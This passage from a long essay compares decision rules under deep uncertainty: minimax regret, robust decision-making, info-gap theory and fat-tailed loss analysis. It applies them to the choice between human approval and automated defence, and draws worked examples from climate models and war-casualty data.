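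Manski's guarantee holds but is weak. None of the three options in the enlarged table dominates another, so the defender could pick any of them, even the first strike, without choosing a dominated option. The guarantee also doesn't justify letting a strike that nobody will order determine whether a machine may respond alone.

The economist Jörg Stoye's work gives a more precise answer, because it shows how much independence the rule keeps. As Anderson and Zachary summarise it, Stoye lists eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. Two of them are limited forms of the condition that Chernoff wanted:

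- If no option's result depends on the state, adding an option cannot change the choice, unless the new option is itself chosen.
- If in each state at least one existing option does as well as the new one or better, adding the new one cannot change the choice, unless it is itself chosen. The existing option that does so may differ from state to state.

The second protects the defender from the decoy effect, in which shoppers sometimes change their choice when a seller adds a plainly inferior product. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding a dominated option cannot change the choice under minimax regret, because such an option is never the best in any state. A new option can have an effect only if it is strictly the best in at least one state, as the first strike is in state 4. Even then, the choice may not change. With the other numbers unchanged, the strike reverses the choice only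 if its loss in state 4 is below 1,010.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats these reversals as a sign that the chooser does not know the probabilities. This fits the arithmetic, because if the defender has probabilities and minimises average regret, the benchmark in each state is the same for every option. The options then rank exactly as they do by expected loss, and adding or removing an unchosen option cannot change their order. The reversals appear only when the defender minimises the maximum regret instead of the average.

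Anderson and Zachary mention measuring regret against the average of the options in each state instead of the best. By that measure, full automation comes out best in Table 2 both without the first strike and with it (about 3,170 against 5,160 for human approval and 5,470 for the strike). But the average also depends on which options are listed, so adding or removing one could still change the choice between the others in other cases. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, set out eight properties that a good criterion should have. None of the usual criteria had all eight, and an iterated form of minimax regret had them all only for some decision problems.

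### Automating some sites and not others

So far the defender has had to choose one option for everything. Manski studied a planner who can divide a population between two treatments. A planner using maximin still gives everyone the same treatment, but one using minimax regret divides them, because any uniform choice could be wrong for everybody.

Suppose the defender in Table 2 protects many separate sites and automates a share f of them. In state 2, the sites that still need human approval suffer, and the regret is 7,990(1 − f). In state 3, the automated sites suffer, and the regret is 7,000f. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

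f = 7,990 / (7,990 + 7,000) ≈ 53%.

The largest regret is then about 3,730, just over half the figure for full automation. In Table 1, the same method puts a quarter of the sites under limited automation and leaves the rest under human approval, which lowers the largest regret from 90 to 75.

This depends on losses adding up site by site and on what happens at one site not affecting the others. Manski states the second condition for medical treatment, where one patient's treatment must not change another patient's outcome. Vaccination against an infectious disease would violate it, and so might the defence of a connected network.

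If a fault at one automated site can spread to every other site, the loss in state 3 is 7,000 whether the defender automates 53% of the sites or all of them. The split then does no better than full automation. If instead an attack can enter through a site that is waiting for approval and spread from there, the loss in state 2 is 8,000 unless every site is automated, and the split has a largest regret of 7,990. A worm like Slammer is this kind of attack. The argument for the split still holds if all the automated sites run the same flawed software and fail together, because the calculation already assumes that they do, provided the failure does not spread to the other sites.

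Some defences cannot be divided. A country with a single command system could toss a weighted coin to decide whether to automate it, and the average regret in each state would match that of the split. After the toss, though, the system would be either automated or not, and the country would again face a possible regret of 7,990 or 7,000.

### Odds that nobody believes

Minimax regret needs no probabilities and ignores any the defender has, so every listed state counts in full, however unlikely it is. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic fault in Table 2 were 90% and the chance of a fast attack were one in a billion, human approval would have an expected loss of almost nothing and full automation one of about 6,300. The largest regrets would still be 7,990 for human approval and 7,000 for full automation, so the rule would still automate. Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies here too,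 but minimax regret can be reckless about the defender's own system as well as about the enemy.

The choice between the two options in Table 2 depends on two numbers, the regret of human approval in state 2 and that of full automation in state 3. Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this. When a decision sets n quantities, such as how much of each kind of power station to build, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. The share of sites to automate is one quantity, and its two scenarios are states 2 and 3. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

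Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe the rule as a game against "Nature", an opponent who picks the odds that make the defender's regret as large as possible. The minimax-regret choice is also the best choice by expected value for someone who believes those odds. For the 53% split, they are a 47% chance of state 2 (an attack on a sound system), a 53% chance of state 3 (a fault without an attack), and no chance of anything else. Leaving out the quiet year doesn't affect the choice, because neither option loses anything in it, but the ratio between the other two states does. A defender who automates 53% of the sites is acting as if the fault were slightly more likely than the attack. Someone who puts the attack at 30% and the fault at 1% would reject those odds and automate everything.

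Lim and Park propose this comparison as a test of whether a choice is credible, and they are most concerned with choices made before the evidence arrives. A drug regulator may publish a rule for approving drugs and then want to refuse a drug that satisfies it. Similarly, a ministry could use minimax regret to set a pass mark for trials of an automated defence, then be unwilling to deploy the system when it passes. Lim and Park recommend criteria under which the plan and the later choice agree. These require the chooser to have some idea of which results are likely, but not of how likely each state is. Opocher finds that regret is the standard measure in research on choosing policies from data, but notes a common criticism that the worst cases behind the guarantees are often implausible.

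Savage later abandoned the rule. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices", meaning tools of the school that avoids personal probabilities.

### A test on 100 climate models

Minimax regret looks arbitrary on a small table of numbers. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) shows how it behaves on a large problem. The study applies the rule to integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. Experts disagree about what such a model should contain and have no agreed probabilities for the alternatives.

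Rennels and colleagues built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were true. They then tried each of these 100 policies in each of the 100 models, which gave 10,000 regrets, and picked the policy whose largest regret was smallest.

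That policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Peak warming under the chosen policy averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. For all the candidates, it averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C.

The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes causes, on average, four times the regret of an equal shortfall, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as great. The highest regrets come from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. In Table 2, by contrast, keeping human approval is the larger mistake. Minimax regret favours whichever option has the smaller worst-case regret, whether that means caution or action.

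Rennels and colleagues compared the minimax regret policy with one that gives all 100 models equal probability and maximises average welfare. The second policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to the shift from expected value to an aversion to regret. Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. The candidate with the smallest average regret also reached zero in 2050, yet minimising average regret over equally weighted models is equivalent to maximising average welfare. Two policies that follow the same criterion therefore differ by almost thirty years. The slower one came from a separate calculation and was not among the 100 candidates, each of which is the best policy for some single model. Much of the gap may come from this restricted list of candidates rather than from the attitude to regret. Among the candidates, moving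 from average regret to largest regret changed little before 2050, but after that date the minimax regret policy starts removing carbon from the air several decades earlier.

The result also depends on how the models treat extremes. In the model that links warming to growth, cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland could gain thousands of times their expected GDP, so Rennels and colleagues capped the gain at 500%. They report that a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the distant future, generally slows the cuts but leaves the main findings in place. The policies in the study stay fixed as governments learn more, whereas a real government could change a policy that turned out to be wrong and avoid part of the regret calculated for it.

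## Robust decision-making

The climate study that tried 100 policies in 100 models chose among them by their largest regret. Analysts using robust decision-making (RDM) also test every option in many possible futures, but they look for one that does acceptably in most of them and use the failures to improve the options. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed RDM around 2000, after years of argument at the institute about combat simulations that nobody could validate. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

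### How the method works

Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes the method for security planners. It comes to five steps:

1. The people who must decide list the uncertainties they cannot control, the actions open to them, the models that link actions to results, and the measures of success.
2. A computer runs each option through a large set of futures, each with different values for the uncertainties. Nobody gives the futures probabilities at this stage.
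3. Search algorithms find what the failures of each option have in common.
4. The group redesigns the options to remove those weaknesses and runs them again.
5. Analysts show the trade-offs that remain, including which beliefs about the future would favour which option, and the group chooses.

Popper's planners ask what they would have to believe in order to prefer one plan to another, whereas most analyses begin by deciding what the future will probably be like. People who disagree about the future may therefore still agree on a plan. This approach suits a vendor and a safety engineer whose values for p differ by a factor of a thousand.

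*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the scale of such work with an early study by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, and the two combined. There were too many combinations of assumptions to test them all, so an algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. The analysts then found the five uncertainties that mattered most to the choice of policy. The combined policy did better than the tax alone if severe climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely. The method's last step is to search the untested combinations for counterexamples.

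In robust decision-making (RDM), "acceptably" means meeting a set standard, which may be a fixed limit on losses or, more often, a limit on regret. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets such a standard instead of looking for the best one.

### Twelve futures for Table 1

Suppose the defender in Table 1 thinks p could be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and q could be 0.05, 0.3 or 0.8. That makes 12 futures. The expected loss under human approval is 5, 30 or 80, depending only on q. For the other two options it is:

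| p | Limited, q = 0.05 | Limited, q = 0.3 | Limited, q = 0.8 | Full, q = 0.05 | Full, q = 0.3 | Full, q = 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 13.4 | 32.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 13.7 | 32.7 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 16.3 | 35.1 | 100 | 103 | 108 |
| 10% | 33.5 | 42.1 | 59.2 | 1,000 | 1,003 | 1,007 |

If the defender sets a limit of 60 on expected loss, limited automation stays within it in all 12 futures, human approval in 8 and full automation in 6. Human approval fails when q is above 0.6, whatever p is. Full automation fails once p rises above a value between 0.5% and 0.6%, and q makes little difference.

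Limited automation has the smallest expected loss in only four of the futures, but it comes second in the other eight. Popper describes the same pattern in a comparison of four plans, where a hybrid was second best at most points. He calls this "failing gracefully". Regret gives a similar picture. In its worst future, limited automation loses 28.5 more than the best option there, compared with 71 for human approval and about 995 for full automation. (Minimax regret chose human approval in Table 1 because it compared single states and used no probabilities at all.)

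This is the case for limited automation as the robust option, and it depends heavily on the limit:

| Limit on expected loss | Human approval passes | Limited automation passes | Full automation passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 60 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 80 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Human approval does better at a limit of 30 and ties at 80. Anyone who sees the results before setting the limit can therefore choose one that favours either option. The limit needs to be justified by something outside the table, such as the yearly loss that a company's reserves could cover. Even then, a limit on expected loss does not cap the actual loss. For example, full automation meets the limit at p = 0.1%, although a fault would still cause a loss of 10,000.

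The results also depend on the ranges chosen for p and q. Limited automation passes in its hardest future by less than one point. If the highest value of p were 20% instead of 10%, it would pass in 9 futures, only one more than human approval. If the highest value of q were 0.5 instead of 0.8, human approval would also pass in all 12 futures.

The results also suggest how to redesign the options. Human approval fails only where attacks are frequent, so the defender could reduce the loss of 100 from an attack. If better preparation cut that loss to 70 and cost 2 a year, the expected loss at q = 0.8 would be 58, and human approval would pass in all 12 futures and at any higher p. Limited automation fails first when p is high, so the defender could tighten its bounds. If that lowered the loss from a fault from 300 to 200 and raised the loss from an attack from 40 to 50, the option would still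 pass in all 12. It would also pass at p = 20%, unless q was 0.8. However, its expected loss would be up to 8 higher when attacks are frequent and faults are rare.

In Table 2, with the same 12 futures and a limit of 60, full automation passes in 6 and human approval in none. With a limit of 1,000, full automation passes in all 12 and human approval in 4. Human approval has the smaller expected loss in only one future, where p is 10% and q is 0.05. A defender who cannot accept an expected loss of several hundred therefore has reason to look for a third option.

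### Whether counting brings the probabilities back

The values of p in the 12 futures rise tenfold at each step. If they rose evenly instead, from 2.5% to 5%, 7.5% and 10%, the number of futures in which full automation passes would fall from 6 to 0, even though the highest value would be the same and nobody would have learned anything new about the machine.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a general form of this worry. To say that an option does well in "most" futures, an analyst has to give each future some weight, and weights that add up to one look very much like probabilities. RDM's history supports this suspicion, since Lempert has cited as an inspiration Martin Starr's "domain criterion" from the 1960s, which explicitly treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely. Savage had already pointed out that someone with probabilities over probabilities can average them into a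 single probability. A defender who distrusts single estimates but weights the 12 futures equally is therefore unknowingly assuming that p is about 2.8% and q about 0.38. At those values the expected losses are 38 for human approval, 24 for limited automation and 281 for full automation.

They answer that the weights need not be probabilities. Probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. But if the evidence is too limited to support any precise value of p, no single value is the correct one to believe, and the right response is to adopt the whole range. A weight on part of that range measures how much of the range supports an option, not how likely that part is.

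Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this will persuade. They note that writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which implies that a true value exists. They also find the objection harder to escape when the analyst counts states of the world, since one of those is certainly true. For the defender, the reply seems to work better for q than for p. An adversary may not yet have decided anything, so there may be no fact for q to match, whereas a given system under given conditions plausibly has a definite failure rate, even if nobody can measure it.

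The defender does not always need to decide how to weight the futures. An option that passes in every listed future gets the top score under any weights, as limited automation does here by passing in all 12. The weights matter once every option fails in at least one future, which happens here if the limit drops from 60 to 50.

### Why settle for good enough

The other challenge is that an analyst could value robustness without satisficing, by choosing the option that is best in the most futures, as Starr's criterion does. In Table 1, full automation is best in five of the 12 futures, limited automation in four and human approval in three. An analyst using this criterion would therefore choose full automation, although its expected loss is at least 100 in half of the futures.

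Simon defended satisficing for people who examine options one at a time and save effort by stopping at the first that will do. His defence does not help much here, because an RDM group has all its options in view. Mogensen and Thorstad instead argue from voting, treating each set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each votes only for its favourite option, so similar options can split the vote, whereas under satisficing each approves every option that meets the standard.

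Suppose two vendors offer full automation, and one system does slightly better when q is 0.8 and the other when q is lower. The two systems now get two and three votes respectively, so limited automation wins with its four, even though it has not changed. With a fixed limit of 60, adding the second vendor does not change any other option's score. Mogensen and Thorstad think this protection is especially valuable in policy, because anyone can divide one option into many slightly different versions.

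The protection disappears if the standard is a limit on regret, since a new option can change the regret of the others. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed limit, contrary to the usual practice in RDM. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret as a way to avoid choices that would look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a catastrophe is bad in itself, however little anyone could have done about it. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if people learned at the same moment that it had become unavoidable. This counts against minimax regret's treatment of state 4 in Table 2, where a loss of 9,000 carried little weight because the alternative was a loss of 8,000.

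The voting argument shows only that approving acceptable options beats voting for a favourite. Other voting methods need no limit and may beat both. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest obstacle to their case. Satisficing also discards information. With a limit of 60, it treats expected losses of 100 and 1,007 as the same failure. A defender can recover some of this information by using the limit to make a shortlist and then comparing the shortlisted options in more detail, which would also remove any dominated option.

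### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also uses a fixed standard, but without a list of futures. The analyst starts from a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before an option fails. Let p₀ and q₀ be the estimates and K the limit on expected loss. The robustness of option c is

α(c) = the largest α for which E[L(c)] ≤ K whenever p and q are within a proportional error α of p₀ and q₀.

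An α of 1 means that the true values could be up to twice the estimates. With p₀ = 0.1%, q₀ = 0.3 and K = 60 in Table 1, human approval has a robustness of 1, because it fails once q passes 0.6. Full automation has a robustness of about 4, and limited automation about 76, since it can tolerate a p of 7.7% even if an attack is certain.

*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) applies the theory to a defence budget. A government divides its spending between high-technology forces, with precision weapons and satellites, and large traditional ones. The paper assumes that both kinds of spending make an attack less likely and less damaging. Like full automation, high-technology forces keep the losses from most attacks lower but are more prone to catastrophic failure, which the paper defines as damage above 60% of national output.

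Ben-Gad and colleagues express the minimum acceptable result as a loss of consumption, compared with what the best budget would deliver if the estimates were correct. A government that accepts a larger possible loss can protect itself against larger errors:

| Largest acceptable loss of consumption | High-technology forces (% of resources) | Traditional forces (% of resources) | Error tolerated | Expected cost if the estimates are right |
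|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5.2 | 4.0 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 6.2 | 30% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 7.6 | 11.6 | 67% | 4.9% |

The top row is the budget that maximises expected utility. As Ben-Gad and colleagues stress, it has no robustness, which is true by definition because any unfavourable error puts the maximum out of reach. The same budget would tolerate some error if the government required less utility from it. The more useful finding is that the first gains in robustness cost little. For an expected cost of 0.3% of consumption, the government gets a plan that survives a 14% error in both the chance of attack and the distribution of damage.

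Most of the extra money goes to traditional forces because Ben-Gad and colleagues assume that these forces guard better against extreme damage. Given that assumption and the illustrative figures, the study cannot settle what a real country should buy. They do think that the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed the same weakness in the American army's plans for high-technology warfare.

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory measures robustness only outwards from the first estimate. Under severe uncertainty that estimate may be badly wrong, which would make the robustness figure badly wrong too. He regards the method as a form of maximin restricted to values near that estimate. Ben-Haim denies that it is a worst-case method, because α has no upper bound and so the theory never identifies a worst case.

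Robustness depends heavily on the starting estimate of p (Table 1). If the defender replaces the estimate of 0.1% with the vendor's claim of 0.01%, the robustness of full automation rises from 4 to 49. Full automation then appears to tolerate a fiftyfold error in p, yet it still fails at the same value, about 0.5%. Allowing for a flawed safety analysis raised the vendor's figure to about 0.5% earlier, which leaves no margin. If the estimate is 1%, full automation fails even with no error in the estimate. If it is 10%, human approval is more robust than limited automation. A defender would do better to report the value of p at which each option fails than to report a multiple of an estimate that may have come from someone selling the system.

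### Security planning and AI

Popper begins his case for robustness in national security by noting that American intelligence gave no reliable warning of Iran's revolution, the Soviet collapse, the attacks of September 2001 or the Arab Spring. He argues that more detailed models may make this problem worse by giving planners an "illusion of control". Doubts also get lost as reports move up an organisation, because the analysts who gather the evidence know how weak it is but the leaders receive a summary. In this way, a minister could easily receive a test team's estimate of p without its range.

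Popper recommends agreeing in advance on warning signs and on how the plan should change if they appear. He also wants people to stay in the process, because making a machine the decision system means giving up some human control to algorithms that observers may not be able to follow and that may be biased by their training data. RDM would help a defender set the bounds of an automated system months ahead, but not respond in the seconds after an alarm. Popper acknowledged in 2022 that the American security establishment had no complete example of such a process, so his case rests on argument and on experience in other fields.

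Jackson (2026) applies parts of this approach to AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper. He considers four futures in which AI brings large benefits but causes accidents of different severity, and argues that the ability to withstand and recover from accidents is useful in all four. In the milder futures it protects profits, and in the worst it may decide whether an organisation or even a state survives. The paper uses only four narratives rather than thousands of model runs, but its advice also applies to Table 1. If better recovery halved the loss from a fault under full automation to 5,000, that option would pass in 9 of the 12 futures instead of 6, with no change in p.

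Other RAND researchers test governments against one crisis at a time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion while participants work out what an emergency involving advanced AI means for the country. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who should act, but they cannot show how a policy would perform across many futures. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes AI scenario work in general as "much more illustrative than comprehensive".

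Two proposals concern the bounds on automation. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy makes command faster and keeps weapons working when communications fail, but asks Congress to fix by law a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a movable bound, which gives an AI system less authority as evidence about its behaviour worsens and more as the evidence improves. The simulations covered degraded, noisy, improving and reliable systems. This approach should work well for a system that deteriorates visibly, but a catastrophic fault may give no warning.

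### Futures that nobody listed

RDM can test an option only in futures that a person or program has listed. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) note how hard it is to plan for every operational case in high-stakes autonomous systems. Participants can add futures and options at each round, and an algorithm can search for combinations that no person would have tried. But the algorithm varies only the quantities in the model. It could have tried millions of values for fuel, weather and enemy action without finding that the F-22's computers would fail at the date line.

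An option that does well across many known futures may also tend to avoid disaster in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but do not commit to it. It is plausible when the unknown danger resembles the known ones, but much less so when every listed future shares the same mistaken assumption.

All 12 futures for Table 1 assume that the bounds on limited automation always hold, and the loss of 300 depends on that assumption. Suppose the system may cut any single laptop off the network for an hour, and a fault makes it cut off every laptop, hour after hour. Each action is within the bounds, but the total loss could come close to the loss under full automation. If such a fault caused a loss of 5,000, limited automation would pass in only 7 of the 12 futures, one fewer than human approval. An analyst who thinks of this fault can add it to the list, and the defender can then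 cap the total number of actions as well as the size of each.

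## Fat tails and ruin

Table 1 assumes that every catastrophic fault under full automation causes the same loss of 10,000. Real losses would vary. One fault might take a company's network down for a week, while another might start a war. If very large losses are common enough to dominate the average, the distribution of losses has a fat tail.

The usual example is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss that a catastrophic fault can cause, the chance that the loss L exceeds x is

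P(L > x) = (m / x)^α for any x of at least m.

A smaller α means a fatter tail. At α = 2, losses above 100,000 are a hundred times rarer than losses above 10,000, and at α = 1 they are only ten times rarer. The mean loss is αm / (α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, because large losses do not become rare fast enough to offset their size.

Suppose m is 3,333. The table gives the break-even probability between full automation and human approval at q = 0.3:

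| α | Median loss from a fault | Mean loss from a fault | Faults that lose over 1 million | Break-even p |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4,200 | 5,000 | 1 in 27 million | 0.54% |
| 1.5 | 5,300 | 10,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 0.27% |
| 1.1 | 6,300 | 36,700 | 1 in 530 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 6,700 | infinite | 1 in 300 | none |

At α = 1.5, the expected-value rule favours the same option as it did with a fixed loss of 10,000, because it depends only on the mean, which is the same. At α = 1.1, the median loss from a fault is only about a fifth larger than at α = 1.5, but the mean is almost four times as large. At α = 1 or below, full automation has an infinite expected loss at any p above zero. Limited automation still loses only 300 in a fault, provided its bounds hold, so it is the best option at any such p up to about 5.8%.

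There is reason to expect fat tails when an automated defence reacts to an adversary's automated defence. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, notes that fat tails are common in systems whose parts feed back on each other, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. But nobody has recorded enough catastrophic faults in such defences to measure α.

### What a short record can show about the tail

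Suppose a defender has seen ten catastrophic faults and estimates from them that α is 1.5. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 2.6, so the mean loss could be anything from about 5,500 to infinity. Ruling out α = 1.1 would take around 50 faults. At a yearly p of 0.27%, it would take more than 18,000 years to see that many.

Averaging the recorded losses is no better. At α = 1.1, losses above a million account for 57% of the mean, but there is a 98% chance that none of ten faults causes a loss that large. The average loss across the ten would then tend to be about 16,000, less than half the true mean. The defender would probably conclude that faults cause much smaller losses than they do.

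Farber adds that even if the true distribution has a thin tail, nobody can estimate that tail precisely, and a decision-maker who allows for the error ends up with a fat-tailed distribution. Farber takes this point from the economist Martin Weitzman, who made it part of a theorem about climate change.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption to people about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor those people will be. In the model, the value of an extra unit to someone with consumption c is c^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a person consuming a tenth of today's level values an extra unit 100 times as much as a person today does.

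The "dismal theorem" has three premises, which Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out formally. In plain terms:

1. People remain averse to risk as consumption falls towards zero, so the value of an extra unit rises without limit.
2. The logarithm of future consumption follows a distribution whose centre is known but whose spread, s, is not.
3. The analyst starts with beliefs about s that favour no particular scale, giving each value a weight proportional to s^(−k), and then updates them on a finite number of observations, n.

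The third premise leaves some probability on very large values of s, however many observations there are. Averaging over all values of s therefore gives the logarithm of consumption a fat tail, in which the probability of a fall shrinks only as a power of its size. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with the size of the fall. For large falls, this value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of the guaranteed unit is infinite.

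If s were known and the distribution were a bell curve, the same calculation would give a finite number. Weitzman concludes that the less precisely we know the tiny probabilities of disaster, the more weight we should give them, whereas the usual practice is to ignore them until better evidence arrives.

The theorem is relevant to automated defence because the spread of possible losses from a new system is also unknown. If the three premises hold, an engineer who believes that the losses have a thin tail should still use a fat-tailed distribution in the calculations.

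### Replies to Weitzman

Critics have attacked each part of the argument. One objection is that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not mean society should spend everything it has, because further units are worth less. Millner answers that this objection assumes people can pass consumption to the future with certainty. If the protection itself may fail, the expected loss can stay infinite however much they spend.

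The third premise can also be disputed. Another standard way to represent ignorance is to pick the least informative distribution with a given average. This produces a thin tail from the same observations, so the fat tail comes partly from the choice of convention.

The economist William Nordhaus argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem's conclusion requires enough risk aversion as well as fat tails. If the size of an economic collapse follows a Pareto distribution with exponent k, the conclusion holds only if risk aversion, η, is at least 1 + k. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, k was about 4.2, so η would have to be above 5, which is higher than economists normally find.

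The estimate is less reliable for the largest falls. For falls of more than 70%, k was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. A single collapsing country can also get help from others, which might not be possible after a global disaster.

Robert Pindyck, another economist, rejects the premise that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% under the thin tail and 4.1% under the fat one. Without a limit on the value of an extra unit, the fat tail makes preventing warming infinitely valuable. But if that value stops rising before warming reaches nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution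 justifies more spending on prevention, because it makes warming between 2°C and 4.5°C twice as likely.

### Where to put the limit

Nordhaus suggests a way to find out whether a tail matters. A city planning for earthquakes might start with those that come at least once a century and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault line. It would then repeat the analysis with earthquakes that come once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the planners can stop, but if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy.

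The same test works for Table 1. The entries below are break-even values of p at q = 0.3, for different limits on the loss that a fault can cause:

| Largest possible loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.44% | 0.40% | 0.34% |
| 1 million | 0.28% | 0.15% | 0.035% |
| 1 billion | 0.27% | 0.10% | 0.002% |
| no limit | 0.27% | 0.07% | none |

If a loss of 10,000 is already total, α hardly matters, as Pindyck's argument implies. At α = 1.5, the break-even p quickly levels off as the limit on losses rises. At α = 0.6, raising the limit from a million to a billion cuts the break-even p by a factor of about 17, and the defender may have no good reason to prefer either limit.

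Weitzman expected this reply and had already put a floor under consumption in the 2009 model. The floor depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. With η = 2, one plausible figure for that amount puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption, and a figure ten times as large puts it at 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at the lower floor as at the higher one. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer now depends on how much society would pay, which nobody knows.

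He accepts a limit only where strong prior knowledge restricts the total damage. A company whose software can reach only its own network has that knowledge because, apart from harm to customers, it cannot lose more than it is worth, but a state whose system can launch missiles does not. Many modellers impose a limit simply to get an answer. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a climate model that replaces unlimited economic shocks with limited ones so that expected values stay finite.

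Millner thinks Pindyck and Nordhaus are right about the value of consumption, and that most other objections fail once the theorem is stated more generally. He proposes a formula in which even zero consumption is only finitely bad, and a single parameter, ν, sets how bad. In his example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of the guaranteed unit by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further makes little difference. Choosing ν is therefore an ethical judgement about how bad a catastrophe is. A defender makes the same judgement when putting a number on the destruction of a country in a loss table.

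### When the attack has a fat tail too

An attack can also cause losses with no obvious upper limit. For example, the 2016 paper *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* fits power laws to three datasets of war deaths. The exponents correspond to a tail index α of about 0.5 to 0.6, which would make the mean number of deaths infinite.

Whether the mean loss is finite depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) finds exponents equivalent to an α of 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars, but about 1.5 for single events within a war. A defender who counts only the damage from the attack itself may therefore get a finite mean, but including the war that follows may make it infinite.

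Whether the mean loss is infinite also depends on the curve fitted to the data. In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe estimated an α of 0.7 from wars between and within states since 1816, which implies an infinite mean. They then counted each country's deaths separately and fitted a log-gamma curve, which matched the record closely and had a finite mean. The two approaches differ most for wars larger than any in the data, which are the ones that matter for nuclear planning.

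Suppose that losses from the attack and from the fault both have infinite means. Human approval and full automation then both have infinite expected loss, the first because of the attack and the second because of the fault, so expected value cannot rank them. It also doesn't reflect improvements in the defence, because cutting p from 1% to one in a billion would leave the expected loss infinite.

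Real losses are finite, since a war cannot kill more people than are alive. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses this limit to calculate a finite mean for 565 conflicts over two thousand years, and finds that it is at least 1.5 times the recorded average. A related analysis in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) finds that the true mean is at least three times the recorded average. Past wars therefore probably understate the expected loss from an attack, just as past faults would understate the expected loss from a machine.

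Another approach is to calculate both expected losses with the same limit, then raise the limit and see which option remains better. If the attack and the fault have the same α and m, the comparison soon depends on which is more likely, as it roughly did in Table 2. If α differs, the fatter tail always gives the larger expected loss once the limit is high enough, but that limit may be too high to matter in practice. With α = 0.6 for the fault, α = 0.7 for the attack, p = 1% and q = 30%, the attack remains the larger expected loss until the limit reaches about 10^16 times the smallest loss, and no real war or accident could be that much worse than another.

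### Ruin and repeated exposure

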